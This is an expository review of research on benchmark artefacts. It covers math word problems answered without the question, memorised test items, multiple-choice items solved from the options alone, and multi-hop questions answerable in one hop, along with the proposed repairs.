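A solver that scores well without the question may still have understood the story and made a sensible guess about what the question was. Suppose that Jack had 142 pencils and gave 31 of them to Dorothy. Most readers would expect to be asked how many pencils Jack has left, and could answer 111 before seeing the question. The story has two numbers and one event, so few other questions would make sense. Models can sometimes infer a missing question from a list of answer options in a similar way.

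This explanation works less well when a story contains more information. Suppose that Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3 of his. An ordinary school question could be how many pens Jack has now (5), how many Mary has now (8), how many they have together (13) or how many more Mary has than Jack (3). If a solver consistently gives the right answer without seeing the question, it has probably learned which question the dataset's writers tend to choose. That tendency is an artefact, because nothing in the story requires it.

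Patel and colleagues did not ask people to solve the problems without the questions, so there is no measure of how many of the 77.7% a reasonable person could have predicted. The objection makes the deletion results less damning, but it applies only when the question is missing. A sensible reader would abandon the guess after reading a question that asks for something unexpected.

### Changing the question instead of deleting it

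SVAMP, the second half of the work by Patel and colleagues, tests whether solvers do the same. They wrote 1,000 variations on 100 problems from ASDiv-A. No variation needs more than two arithmetic operations. The pens problem illustrates the three kinds of variation. In the original, Jack has 8 pens and gives Mary 3, and the question is how many he has left, so the answer is 8 − 3 = 5.

| Kind of variation | Change to the pens problem | New answer |
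|---|---|---|
| Question sensitivity | The story stays the same, but the question is how many pens Mary has | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Reasoning ability | Mary gives 3 pens to Jack instead | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Structural invariance | The gift comes first in the text and the starting numbers come later | 8 − 3 = 5 |

After training on both MAWPS and ASDiv-A, Graph2Tree scored 43.8% on SVAMP, GTS 41.0% and Seq2Seq 40.3%. The bag-of-words solver scored 18.3%, not far above the 11.7% from always giving the most common template.

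Patel and colleagues also report how Graph2Tree's score changes when they leave out each kind of variation. Without the 462 problems that involve a changed question, it rises by 13.7 points to 57.5%. Its accuracy on those 462 problems must therefore have been

$$\frac{0.438 \times 1000 - 0.575 \times 538}{462} \approx 28\%$$

This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the solver gave too little weight to the question. The story stays much the same but the correct answer changes, and the solver usually answers incorrectly even though it is given the question. The objection that the questions are predictable doesn't explain this failure.

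However, some of the errors on changed questions may come from difficulty in choosing which numbers to use rather than from ignoring the question. Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the SVAMP problems that contain two numbers but only 25.4% of those with three. With two numbers, the solver only has to choose an operation. The pens problem has three, so the solver also has to match each number to its owner to work out which one to leave out.

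When Patel and colleagues removed the questions from SVAMP, Graph2Tree's score fell to 30.8%, less than half its score on ASDiv-A without the questions. They take this to mean that SVAMP depends more on the question. The difference is real but modest, because Graph2Tree's score with the questions included was also almost 50% lower on SVAMP than on ASDiv-A. Without the questions, it kept 70% of its full score on SVAMP, compared with 78% on ASDiv-A and 88% on MAWPS.

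Adding some 800 SVAMP problems to the training data raised the best solver's score by about 21 points, to about 65%, even though the test problems were based on different original problems. That is still below its score on ASDiv-A, but the size of the improvement suggests that the training data caused much of the failure. These solvers could learn to pay more attention to the question if the training problems required it.

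In their survey, *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022) blame both the datasets and the design of the solvers. In one example, John has 5 apples and Mary has 2 more than John. A BERT-based solver could work out how many apples Mary has but not who has fewer. This is poor evidence that the solver didn't understand the problem, since it could only output equations and the answer is a name. In a fairer example, the same solver couldn't work out what must be added to two to make five, which has an arithmetic answer.

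### Language models now solve almost all of SVAMP

The solvers of 2021 were small, specialised networks, and general-purpose language models have since overtaken them. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to about 98% of problems from SVAMP and similar collections. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small model, with 3 billion parameters, scored between 76% and 89% on the different types of SVAMP problem before the extra training that the paper proposes.

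Many of the remaining errors come from flaws in the dataset. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) manually checked every problem in SVAMP's 300-problem test set that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. They discarded 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to 3 more. On the 273 problems that remained, OpenAI's o1 made no errors at its highest setting, and the August version of GPT-4o made 7. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) likewise attributes many of GPT-4o's SVAMP errors to ambiguous wording.

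One of the wrong reference answers fits the expected question instead of the one asked. The problem describes 14 bags that hold equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The reference answer was 2, the number of cookies in each bag, but the correct answer is 14, which is given in the problem's first sentence.

Newer kinds of altered problem still caused trouble for models from 2024 and 2025. Vendrow and colleagues ask how many 6-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students each. The answer is exactly 737, but the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answers were prime numbers. The model may have learned to round up from textbook bus problems, where the division usually leaves a remainder.

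*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* also tested nonsensical problems, which the models declined to solve in only about a third of cases. All five models also did poorly on "p-problems", the term in mathematics education for problems where the obvious calculation gives an unrealistic answer. As in the earlier failures, the models do the usual calculation for a familiar kind of story. These failures don't show that the models overlook the question in ordinary problems, and their SVAMP scores suggest that they mostly don't.

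### Completing a problem from memory

A language model can also do well on a public test because its pre-training data included the problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem, which often left out much of the information needed to solve it. They let the models continue the text, then measured how often a model reproduced the missing part word for word and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

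Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, was given only the opening words of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It wrote the rest of the original problem, which is about whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. The opening words do not contain enough information to work out that answer.

Given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the more specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. With the full text, it answered 72.2% correctly. It solved four of the 30 problems from AIME, a 2024 competition, whether it saw the whole of each problem or only the first 40%.

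Wu and colleagues contrast Qwen with Llama3.1-8B, which completed the text of 3.8% of the truncated MATH-500 problems and correctly answered 2.4%. The 2.4% is of little use for comparison because this version of Llama solved only 1.6% of the problems even with the full text. The instruction-tuned version, which has extra training to follow requests, is a fairer comparison.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Full text | First 60% | Share of score kept |
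|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 53.6 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 31.8 | 38% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 15.0 | 34% |

The two instruction-tuned models kept similar shares of their scores, so the answers alone don't clearly distinguish a model that has memorised the test from one that hasn't. A model can sometimes guess the rest of a problem, or reach the right number by luck. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that luck is possible, since they counted any continuation that contained the right answer as correct.

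The word-for-word completions are much stronger evidence. Given 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but none of the 100 in LiveMathBench, a newer set from May 2025. It also answered only 2% of the truncated LiveMathBench problems correctly, but this adds little because it solved only 7% when given the full text.

Artefacts and memorisation both let a model answer with part of the problem missing, but they are different causes. A solver that has learned an artefact, such as a tendency for stories about giving to end in subtraction, can apply it to new problems by the same writers, and will fail when a writer breaks the pattern. Memorising a problem helps only with that problem and doesn't depend on any pattern in the dataset. Careful writing can reduce artefacts, but it can't prevent memorisation once the problems are online, so the remedy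 is to test on new problems.

The 2021 scores on problems with the question removed can't come from memorised answers in this sense, because the solvers learned to write equations from training sets that excluded the test problems. But similar training problems may have helped them. Sundaram and colleagues note that the problems in these datasets overlap heavily in both wording and equations, so a test story could be nearly the same as a training story with different numbers.

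Memorisation could also have inflated the recent scores on SVAMP, which has been public since 2021 and was not among the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues tested. The faulty problems provide a rough check, because a model that had memorised the reference answers would repeat the wrong ones. The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made an average of 18.8 errors on the original 300 problems and 4.3 after the corrections, so their answers differed from the reference answer on about half of the 30 faulty problems. Vendrow and colleagues had found those problems by looking for such differences, but a different answer from one model was enough to trigger a check, so an average of half suggests that the models were mostly working the answers out.

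## Can a model choose the right option from the options alone?

A multiple-choice item always includes the correct answer, so a model could pick it even without being given the question. In a choices-only test, the experimenter deletes the question and asks the model to pick one of the options.

Consider an invented item with the question "Which of these animals must come to the surface to breathe?" and the options (A) shark, (B) tuna, (C) dolphin and (D) salmon. A model that sees only the four names could arrive at C by three routes:

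- **Recalling the item.** If the model's pre-training text included this quiz and its answer key, the four names might be enough to bring back "C".
- **Noticing that one option differs from the rest.** Three of the animals are fish, and question writers may tend to make the right answer stand out.
- **Inferring the question.** Three fish and a mammal suggest a question such as "Which of these is a mammal?" The writer asked something else, but the answer is the same.

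Finding the option that differs from the rest only sometimes requires knowledge. A model needs some biology to distinguish a dolphin from a fish, but not to identify "dolphin" as the longest word. Picking the odd one out and inferring the question can both fail, because the same options would also suit "Which of these has a skeleton made of cartilage?", whose answer is the shark.

### Testing the three routes

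In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave choices-only tests to the open language models Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. The test items came from ARC, which has grade-school science questions; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and HellaSwag, which asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday situation. Unlike hypothesis-only classifiers, these models had no extra training. Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples without their questions, followed by the options of a new item.

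The blind baseline always chose the most common answer letter, which is right about a quarter of the time. The models scored significantly higher than this baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may reveal the answer.

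To test for recall, Balepur and colleagues restored the question but made the options useless. They put the correct answer in all four positions, left all four blank, or left the options out. A model could then name the right letter only if it had memorised it. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the letters, but they could still have memorised the wording of the answers, which would help them choose among four different options but not in this test.

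Balepur and colleagues next asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false, again without the question. They left out Falcon, which did very poorly at judging single options. If a model accepted the correct option along with two others, it scored 1/3, as if it had then guessed among the three. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they had been comparing the options. However, judging whether an option like "dolphin" is true or false is barely a meaningful task, so the unfamiliar format could explain some of the difference. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when they judged the endings one at a time, as one would expect if the style of a single ending is a clue.

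In the test of question inference, a model wrote a question to fit the options, then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as choosing directly from the options. The invented questions carried useful information, since replacing them with random benchmark questions lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases.

Balepur and colleagues then read some of the questions Llama 2 generated for ARC. In 50 cases where the model chose the right option, 18 of its questions had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where it chose wrongly, none did. For one item with the options glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle and apple core, Mixtral generated a question about which was most likely to be biodegradable, and the original question was which would decay fastest. Some wrong guesses at the question were just as sensible. Given aluminium, copper, plastic and water, Llama 2 generated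 a question about the best conductor and chose copper, but the original question was which was least likely to let electricity flow.

In another sample, a person answered the questions from Llama 2 that differed in meaning from the original but had an answer among the options. The person chose the correct option 29.3% of the time, not much better than chance. The dolphin item, where the wrong question leads to the right answer, is therefore not typical.

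### Fine-tuning a model on options without questions

A prompted model may miss cues it could learn to use with training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the correct option without ever seeing a question. Their model is the closest recent counterpart to the older fine-tuned models that saw only part of the input. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half the test items and tested it on the other half.

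The last column of the table adjusts for the number of options by dividing the gain over random guessing by the largest possible gain. For MMLU, this is (39 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 19%.

| Benchmark | Random guess (%) | Options only (%) | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |
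| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

The raw accuracies include lucky guesses, so they can't be lower bounds on the share of items that a model can solve without the question, although Chandak and colleagues describe them that way. The last column is a better estimate of that share.

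Efforts to repair a benchmark don't necessarily remove the cues in its options. GoldenSwag's items were chosen to avoid HellaSwag's known problems. Prompted models score lower on it than on HellaSwag when given only the options, but the fine-tuned model still got 93%. MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, which should make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and the options-only score was slightly higher than on MMLU. The score was 61% on a version of MMLU whose questions and options were both generated by a language model.

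Some of the cues are obvious. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen expands. Nine of its options are in joules per kelvin, and the correct one is "0", with no unit. The fine-tuned model got this item right without the question. Gemma 3 27B, which had the question, calculated the change for the gas alone and chose the wrong option.

Not every benchmark has cues this easy to learn. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag but only about the baseline on ARC, where the prompted Llama 2 had done better. They attribute the large models' success on ARC to what those models learned in pre-training. This seems plausible, though T5 may also have had too few ARC examples to learn from.

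### Models that reason before they answer

Newer models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Researchers can compare a model's accuracy with and without these steps, and read the steps for clues to how the model chose its answer.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance when they saw only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (27 according to the paper's introduction) when the models could see the question, but in only 15 when they could not. GPT-5 Mini wrote much more at higher reasoning settings, but its options-only accuracy rose only slightly.

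On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) did almost as well without the question as with it. Their scores with the question may therefore depend heavily on the options. With reasoning, seeing the question made a noticeably larger difference.

Desai, Balepur and Rudinger classified 180 written reasoning traces from three models on ARC to find out how the models chose their answers. Half of the traces led to right answers. In some traces, the models relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, described what the options had in common or guessed the question. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the original question's meaning 83%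 of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it answered incorrectly, the figures were 9% and 13%.

These percentages cover only the traces in which a model guessed a question, so they don't mean that the models recovered the question in 83% of all their successes. The traces also may not describe how the models really chose, although they passed three checks: the models mostly kept the same answers when they reasoned, GPT-5 could predict over 90% of the answers from the traces, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces only as "soft evidence", which seems appropriate.

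Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They used five main formats:

- the options alone
- the question and options together
- the question alone, with a free-form answer
- the question first, with the options shown only after the model had reasoned
- a version in which "none of the above" replaced one option, which was the correct one in a quarter of four-option items

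Raman and colleagues found that, with the options alone, even the weakest reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model. Reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher on average. Some of this gap may come from other differences in training, since they compared different models. The 12-model study, which mostly switched reasoning on and off within the same model, found only a modest effect.

Adding "none of the above" reduced the reasoning models' lead to 5.3 points. The correct answer seems to have been an important clue even without the question. But the reasoning models also chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, more than twice as often as it was correct, apparently because they treated the item as a trick question. This new kind of mistake accounts for some of the reduction.

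The options also helped when the question was present. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to write their own answers. To allow for lucky guesses, Raman and colleagues measured the excess

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

where $A_{\text{options}}$ is the accuracy with $k$ options and $A_{\text{free}}$ is the free-form accuracy. (This is a rearrangement of their formula.) A model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without them would be expected to reach 70% by guessing on the questions it couldn't answer, so its excess is 20 points.

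One innocent explanation for the gap between accuracy with and without the options is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option. Reasoning models did this in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with the options and wrong without them. Strict grading may explain more of the gap. A program checked the free-form answers by fixed rules and marked a number wrong if it had extra digits that were incorrect.

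### Is inferring the question a form of cheating?

Chandak and colleagues see a model's success without the question as a sign that a multiple-choice test measures the wrong skill. The test requires the model to tell one right answer from several wrong ones, but users want it to produce an answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that this success isn't always a flaw, because the model may be using the same knowledge and reasoning the item was meant to test.

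The fine-tuned classifiers are the best evidence of defective tests, because choosing the only number without a unit takes no scientific skill. A repaired ARC item is a smaller example. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, could all belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

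The recovered questions support the more favourable reading, because a model that reconstructs a question from its options and then answers it has done something close to what the item's writer wanted. T5's failure on ARC also suggests that a model needs more than simple regularities in the options to succeed on that benchmark.

Both sides can be right, because a guess can take skill and still make a test less accurate. A model that picks the dolphin because it is the only mammal listed has shown some knowledge of biology, but not that it knows how dolphins breathe. It also relied on a list of options, which users rarely provide. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

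In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) used 820 specially chosen questions to test whether models rely too much on the options even when they can see the question. Chandak and colleagues cite this work in acknowledging that such models don't necessarily do so.

### Counting the flawed items

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to count only the shortcuts that bypass the question. Their tool asks GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options alone and guess the question, then takes a majority vote. It flags an item if the answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the original. On 271 items, GPT-5's judgements about shortcuts agreed with human judgements 82% of the time, while always answering that there was no flaw would have agreed 64% of the time.

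The tool flagged shortcuts in 21% of the items in "ScholarIQA". This is probably Social IQa, a test of social common sense, because the paper's list of 12 benchmarks includes Social IQa but not ScholarIQA. Lucky guesses can also produce a flag. If three models guessed independently, at least two would be right on about 16% of items with four options and 26% of items with three, as in Social IQa. A rate of 21% is therefore weak evidence that the options contain cues.

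*BenchMarker* also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, where models could have memorised them. Every HellaSwag item broke at least two of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Models tended to score higher on items that were online and lower on badly written ones. MMLU-Pro's added options made the test harder, but some were implausible and others were also correct.

### Taking the options away

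The most direct remedy is to show only the question and let the model write its own answer. These answers are hard to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a second language model checks whether the answer means the same thing as a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

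They tested the method on mathematics problems for which a program could check free-form answers reliably. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. The ordinary multiple-choice result scored 0.26, mostly because the model often picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve in free form.

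In a comparison of 17 models, answer matching generally cost no more to run than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

The greater drawback is that many multiple-choice questions have to be dropped because, without their options, they are too vague or have several correct answers. An automatic filter cut MMLU-Pro from about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and human annotators then accepted only 493 of a sample of 800. They accepted 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. MMLU-Pro lost many of its law, psychology and history questions, so the remaining questions are more weighted towards science and mathematics.

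Such a filter would remove the dolphin item too, because "whale" and "seal" would be just as correct without the options. To keep the item, someone would have to rewrite the question or list every acceptable answer. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

As an easier compromise, Raman and colleagues suggest keeping the options but hiding them until the model has finished reasoning. This works for models that can then be limited to answering with a single letter. Most reasoning models can't be limited this way and start reasoning again once they see the options.

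## Why can many multi-hop questions be answered in one hop?

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. One supporting paragraph describes the reserve, which protects bonobo apes, and the other describes the bonobo, "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". A model is meant to identify the bonobo, the bridge entity, from the first paragraph and then find its former name in the second.

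Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) use this question in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* to show how a reader can skip the first step. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so anyone looking for an animal with a former name will find the pygmy chimpanzee without knowing anything about the reserve. The wording also helps, because "former name" in the question nearly matches "formerly called" just before the answer.

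Both shortcuts work only because the other eight paragraphs are weak distractors. If one of them described another animal that had changed its name, the reader would have two candidates and need the reserve to choose between them. HotpotQA often has no such distractor. The crowd workers who wrote the questions never saw the distractors, so they couldn't check that their questions needed both supporting paragraphs. The word-matching search for distractors didn't help here because the question doesn't name an animal.

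### Reading one paragraph or one sentence at a time

Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that can't combine paragraphs. It reads the question with each of ten paragraphs separately, and each time produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. This model scored 67.1 F1 on HotpotQA's development set. The best published system in Min and colleagues' comparison scored 69.8 on the test set, and most of the systems compared could use several paragraphs together.

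The single-paragraph model did well mainly on bridge questions. On comparison questions that clearly need both paragraphs, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, its F1 was 54.5. That is close to chance, since most of these questions have two possible answers.

People can also skip a hop. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the eight distractor paragraphs and the paragraph containing the answer, but without the other supporting paragraph. The students' F1 was 82.1, compared with 87.4 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

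To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question needed | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both supporting paragraphs | 27 |
| One paragraph, because the distractors were weak | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question was redundant | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question had only one step | 8 |
| Unclear (wrong or ambiguous reference answer) | 4 |

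One of the redundant questions asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary for answering the question. Better distractors could fix the 35 questions in the second row but not the 34 in the two rows below it.

The students scored higher than this breakdown suggests. If 27% of questions needed the missing paragraph and the students had failed all of those, they could have scored at most about 73. They probably guessed between two or three plausible candidates or already knew some of the answers.

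Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their models further by having them score each sentence against the question without access to the other sentences. A model succeeded if its top-scoring sentence contained the answer. Their better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a randomly chosen sentence, and on 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, the Wikipedia part of QAngaroo.

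Matching words explains some of these successes. One question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence with the answer describes the Oberoi Group as "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". That sentence shares so many words with the question that a model can find the answer without the sentence connecting the family to the group.

Chen and Durrett observe that a model that could read the whole text did worse than their sentence-by-sentence model, and suggest that the first model may have been relying on single sentences. This comparison is unsound because the model that read the whole text had to produce the exact answer, while the other only had to find the right sentence. Chen and Durrett themselves point out that finding the sentence is easier, since a sentence can contain several plausible answers.

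Their test of WikiHop without its documents is stronger evidence. WikiHop supplies a list of candidate answers, and a model that saw only the question and the candidates chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one example, the question asks for a person's employer and only one candidate is an organisation.

### Adding paragraphs that compete

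If weak distractors let models answer multi-hop questions in one hop, stronger distractors should make this harder. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question and used as distractors the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, then recovered to 60.1 after they retrained it on distractors chosen in the same way. When they restricted the distractors to the same type of entity as the supporting paragraphs, F1 fell to 40.7 and recovered to 58.4 after retraining.

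Min and colleagues conclude that the new distractors were still too weak. The retrained model may also have learned to recognise paragraphs picked to fool the earlier model, which would be a new artefact. Either way, a drop in an existing model's score is not enough to show that a dataset now requires multi-hop reasoning.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, examined 50 bridge questions and found that 26 could be answered by matching words from the second hop. One example is the question of where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer has its headquarters. One paragraph identifies his employer as Tata Consultancy Services, and another gives the company's headquarters as Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can answer "Mumbai" without identifying Warrier's employer. Jiang and Bansal wrote a program to create the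 missing distractors with competing answers.

The program copies the paragraph about Tata and changes Mumbai to Delhi, which has a similar word vector. This alone would create a second correct answer, so the program also replaces the company's name with a random title from elsewhere in the dataset. The fake paragraph describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company headquartered in Delhi. Searching only for a headquarters now turns up two candidates, and the fact that Warrier worked for Tata identifies the right one. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered examples and found none in which the fake paragraph supported a different answer to the full question.

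They tested a model similar to HotpotQA's original baseline on the new data, using exact match:

| Training | Ordinary test | Test with fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 42.3 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary data, and marking the supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| Fake paragraphs added | 41.6 | 37.7 |
| Fake paragraphs added, and marking the supporting sentences | 45.1 | 44.7 |

The first row is good evidence that the model was using the shortcut, because its score fell by more than a third even though the correct answer stayed the same and the evidence for it was still there. In 96% of the cases where the model changed from right to wrong, its new answer included text from a fake paragraph. *Ask to Understand* (2022) reports that another HotpotQA model, DFGN, also did significantly worse on this kind of data.

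The last row suggests that the repair mostly worked against this particular shortcut. A model that had trained with fake paragraphs and learned to identify its evidence did almost as well when the fakes were present as when they weren't. It still scored 43.4 when Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of fakes. But the method can't repair a question that one paragraph answers completely. One such question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence identifies both her debut film and its producers.

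### Measuring disconnected reasoning

A single-paragraph model shows that a model can score well without combining evidence, but not how much of an ordinary model's score needs it. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* presents a probe for estimating this. The idea is that a model that never sees both supporting facts together can't use one to find the other, so any question it still answers correctly doesn't require that connection. For a two-hop question with supporting paragraphs $f_1$ and $f_2$, the experimenter does the following:

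1. Make two copies of the question's ten paragraphs, and delete $f_1$ from one copy and $f_2$ from the other.
2. Have the model answer the question from each copy separately, with a confidence score for each answer.
3. Keep the more confident answer and compare it with the reference.

For the bonobo question, the copy without the paragraph about the reserve still contains the only paragraph about an animal. If the model confidently answers "pygmy chimpanzee" from that copy, the probe counts the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning. A question with three supporting facts can be split in three ways, and the probe uses the split on which the model does best.

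The probe gives a model credit only for questions that it also gets right with all the paragraphs. If $s(q)$ is its F1 on question $q$ with the full text and $s_{\text{probe}}(q)$ is the F1 of the answer kept in step 3, the disconnected part of its score over $n$ questions is

$$\text{DiRe} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} \min\big(s(q),\, s_{\text{probe}}(q)\big)$$

On HotpotQA, the language model XLNet had an F1 of 71.9. The probe attributed all but 17.5 of those points to disconnected reasoning. A much simpler neural network had an F1 of 60.2, with about the same number of points not attributed to disconnected reasoning. By this measure, nearly all of XLNet's advantage came from doing better on questions that don't require a connection. As a check, the probe was also run on a version of XLNet that could read only one paragraph at a time. It attributed almost all of that model's score to disconnected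 reasoning, as it should.

The 17.5 points are a rough estimate. A model that normally connects the two paragraphs may still guess well when one is missing, so the probe can understate how much connecting the model does. The paper acknowledges that this also happens when the model already knows the missing fact. The probe can also overstate connecting, because a model that never connects the paragraphs may still fail if it gives a confident wrong answer from the copy that lacks the answer. Unfamiliarity with the shortened texts doesn't seem to matter much, since scores were about the same with no extra training and after a little training on them.

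The paper also proposes a fix in which each question appears three times, once with both supporting paragraphs and once with each of them missing. The model must identify which versions lack the necessary information, and gets no credit for its answer if it misclassifies any of them. A model that only looks for an animal would wrongly classify the version without the paragraph about the reserve as having enough information.

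An XLNet trained to succeed by disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the altered one. The stricter scoring may account for some of the difference, although the paper argues that it isn't what makes the new test hard. When the model also had to identify the supporting sentences, the disconnected score was 47 with Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, 36 with the new method and 33 with both. Each repair reduced the problem, but a model could still get a substantial score without connecting the facts.

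### Building questions from tested parts

The same four researchers then tried to prevent the problem when writing the questions. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, into questions of two to four hops. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

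They give a simple argument for why questions with more hops encourage shortcuts. Suppose a model answers each single-hop question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then answers all $k$ hops correctly with probability at most $p^k$. Suppose it can also answer the last question without the preceding answer, with probability $r$, which doesn't shrink as the number of hops grows. With $p = 0.8$, reasoning through every hop succeeds 64% of the time for two hops but only 41% for four. A shortcut that works half the time would therefore do worse than reasoning on the two-hop question but better on the four-hop one.

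The key step in building MuSiQue was therefore to keep $r$ low. Trivedi and colleagues deleted the bridge entity from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models along with the supporting paragraph and nine distractors. They usually discarded the question if the models could still find the answer, and only 26.5% of these second questions passed the filter. They also discarded opening questions that a model could answer without any paragraphs.

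Other steps blocked different shortcuts. Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs instead of HotpotQA's ten, and the distractors are paragraphs that other single-hop questions were written about. Trivedi and colleagues also made sure that the training and test questions shared no single-hop questions, answers or supporting paragraphs. Crowd workers then wrote the combined questions in natural language.

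The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset of composed questions. The models had about 20,000 training examples for each dataset, and the scores are answer F1.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
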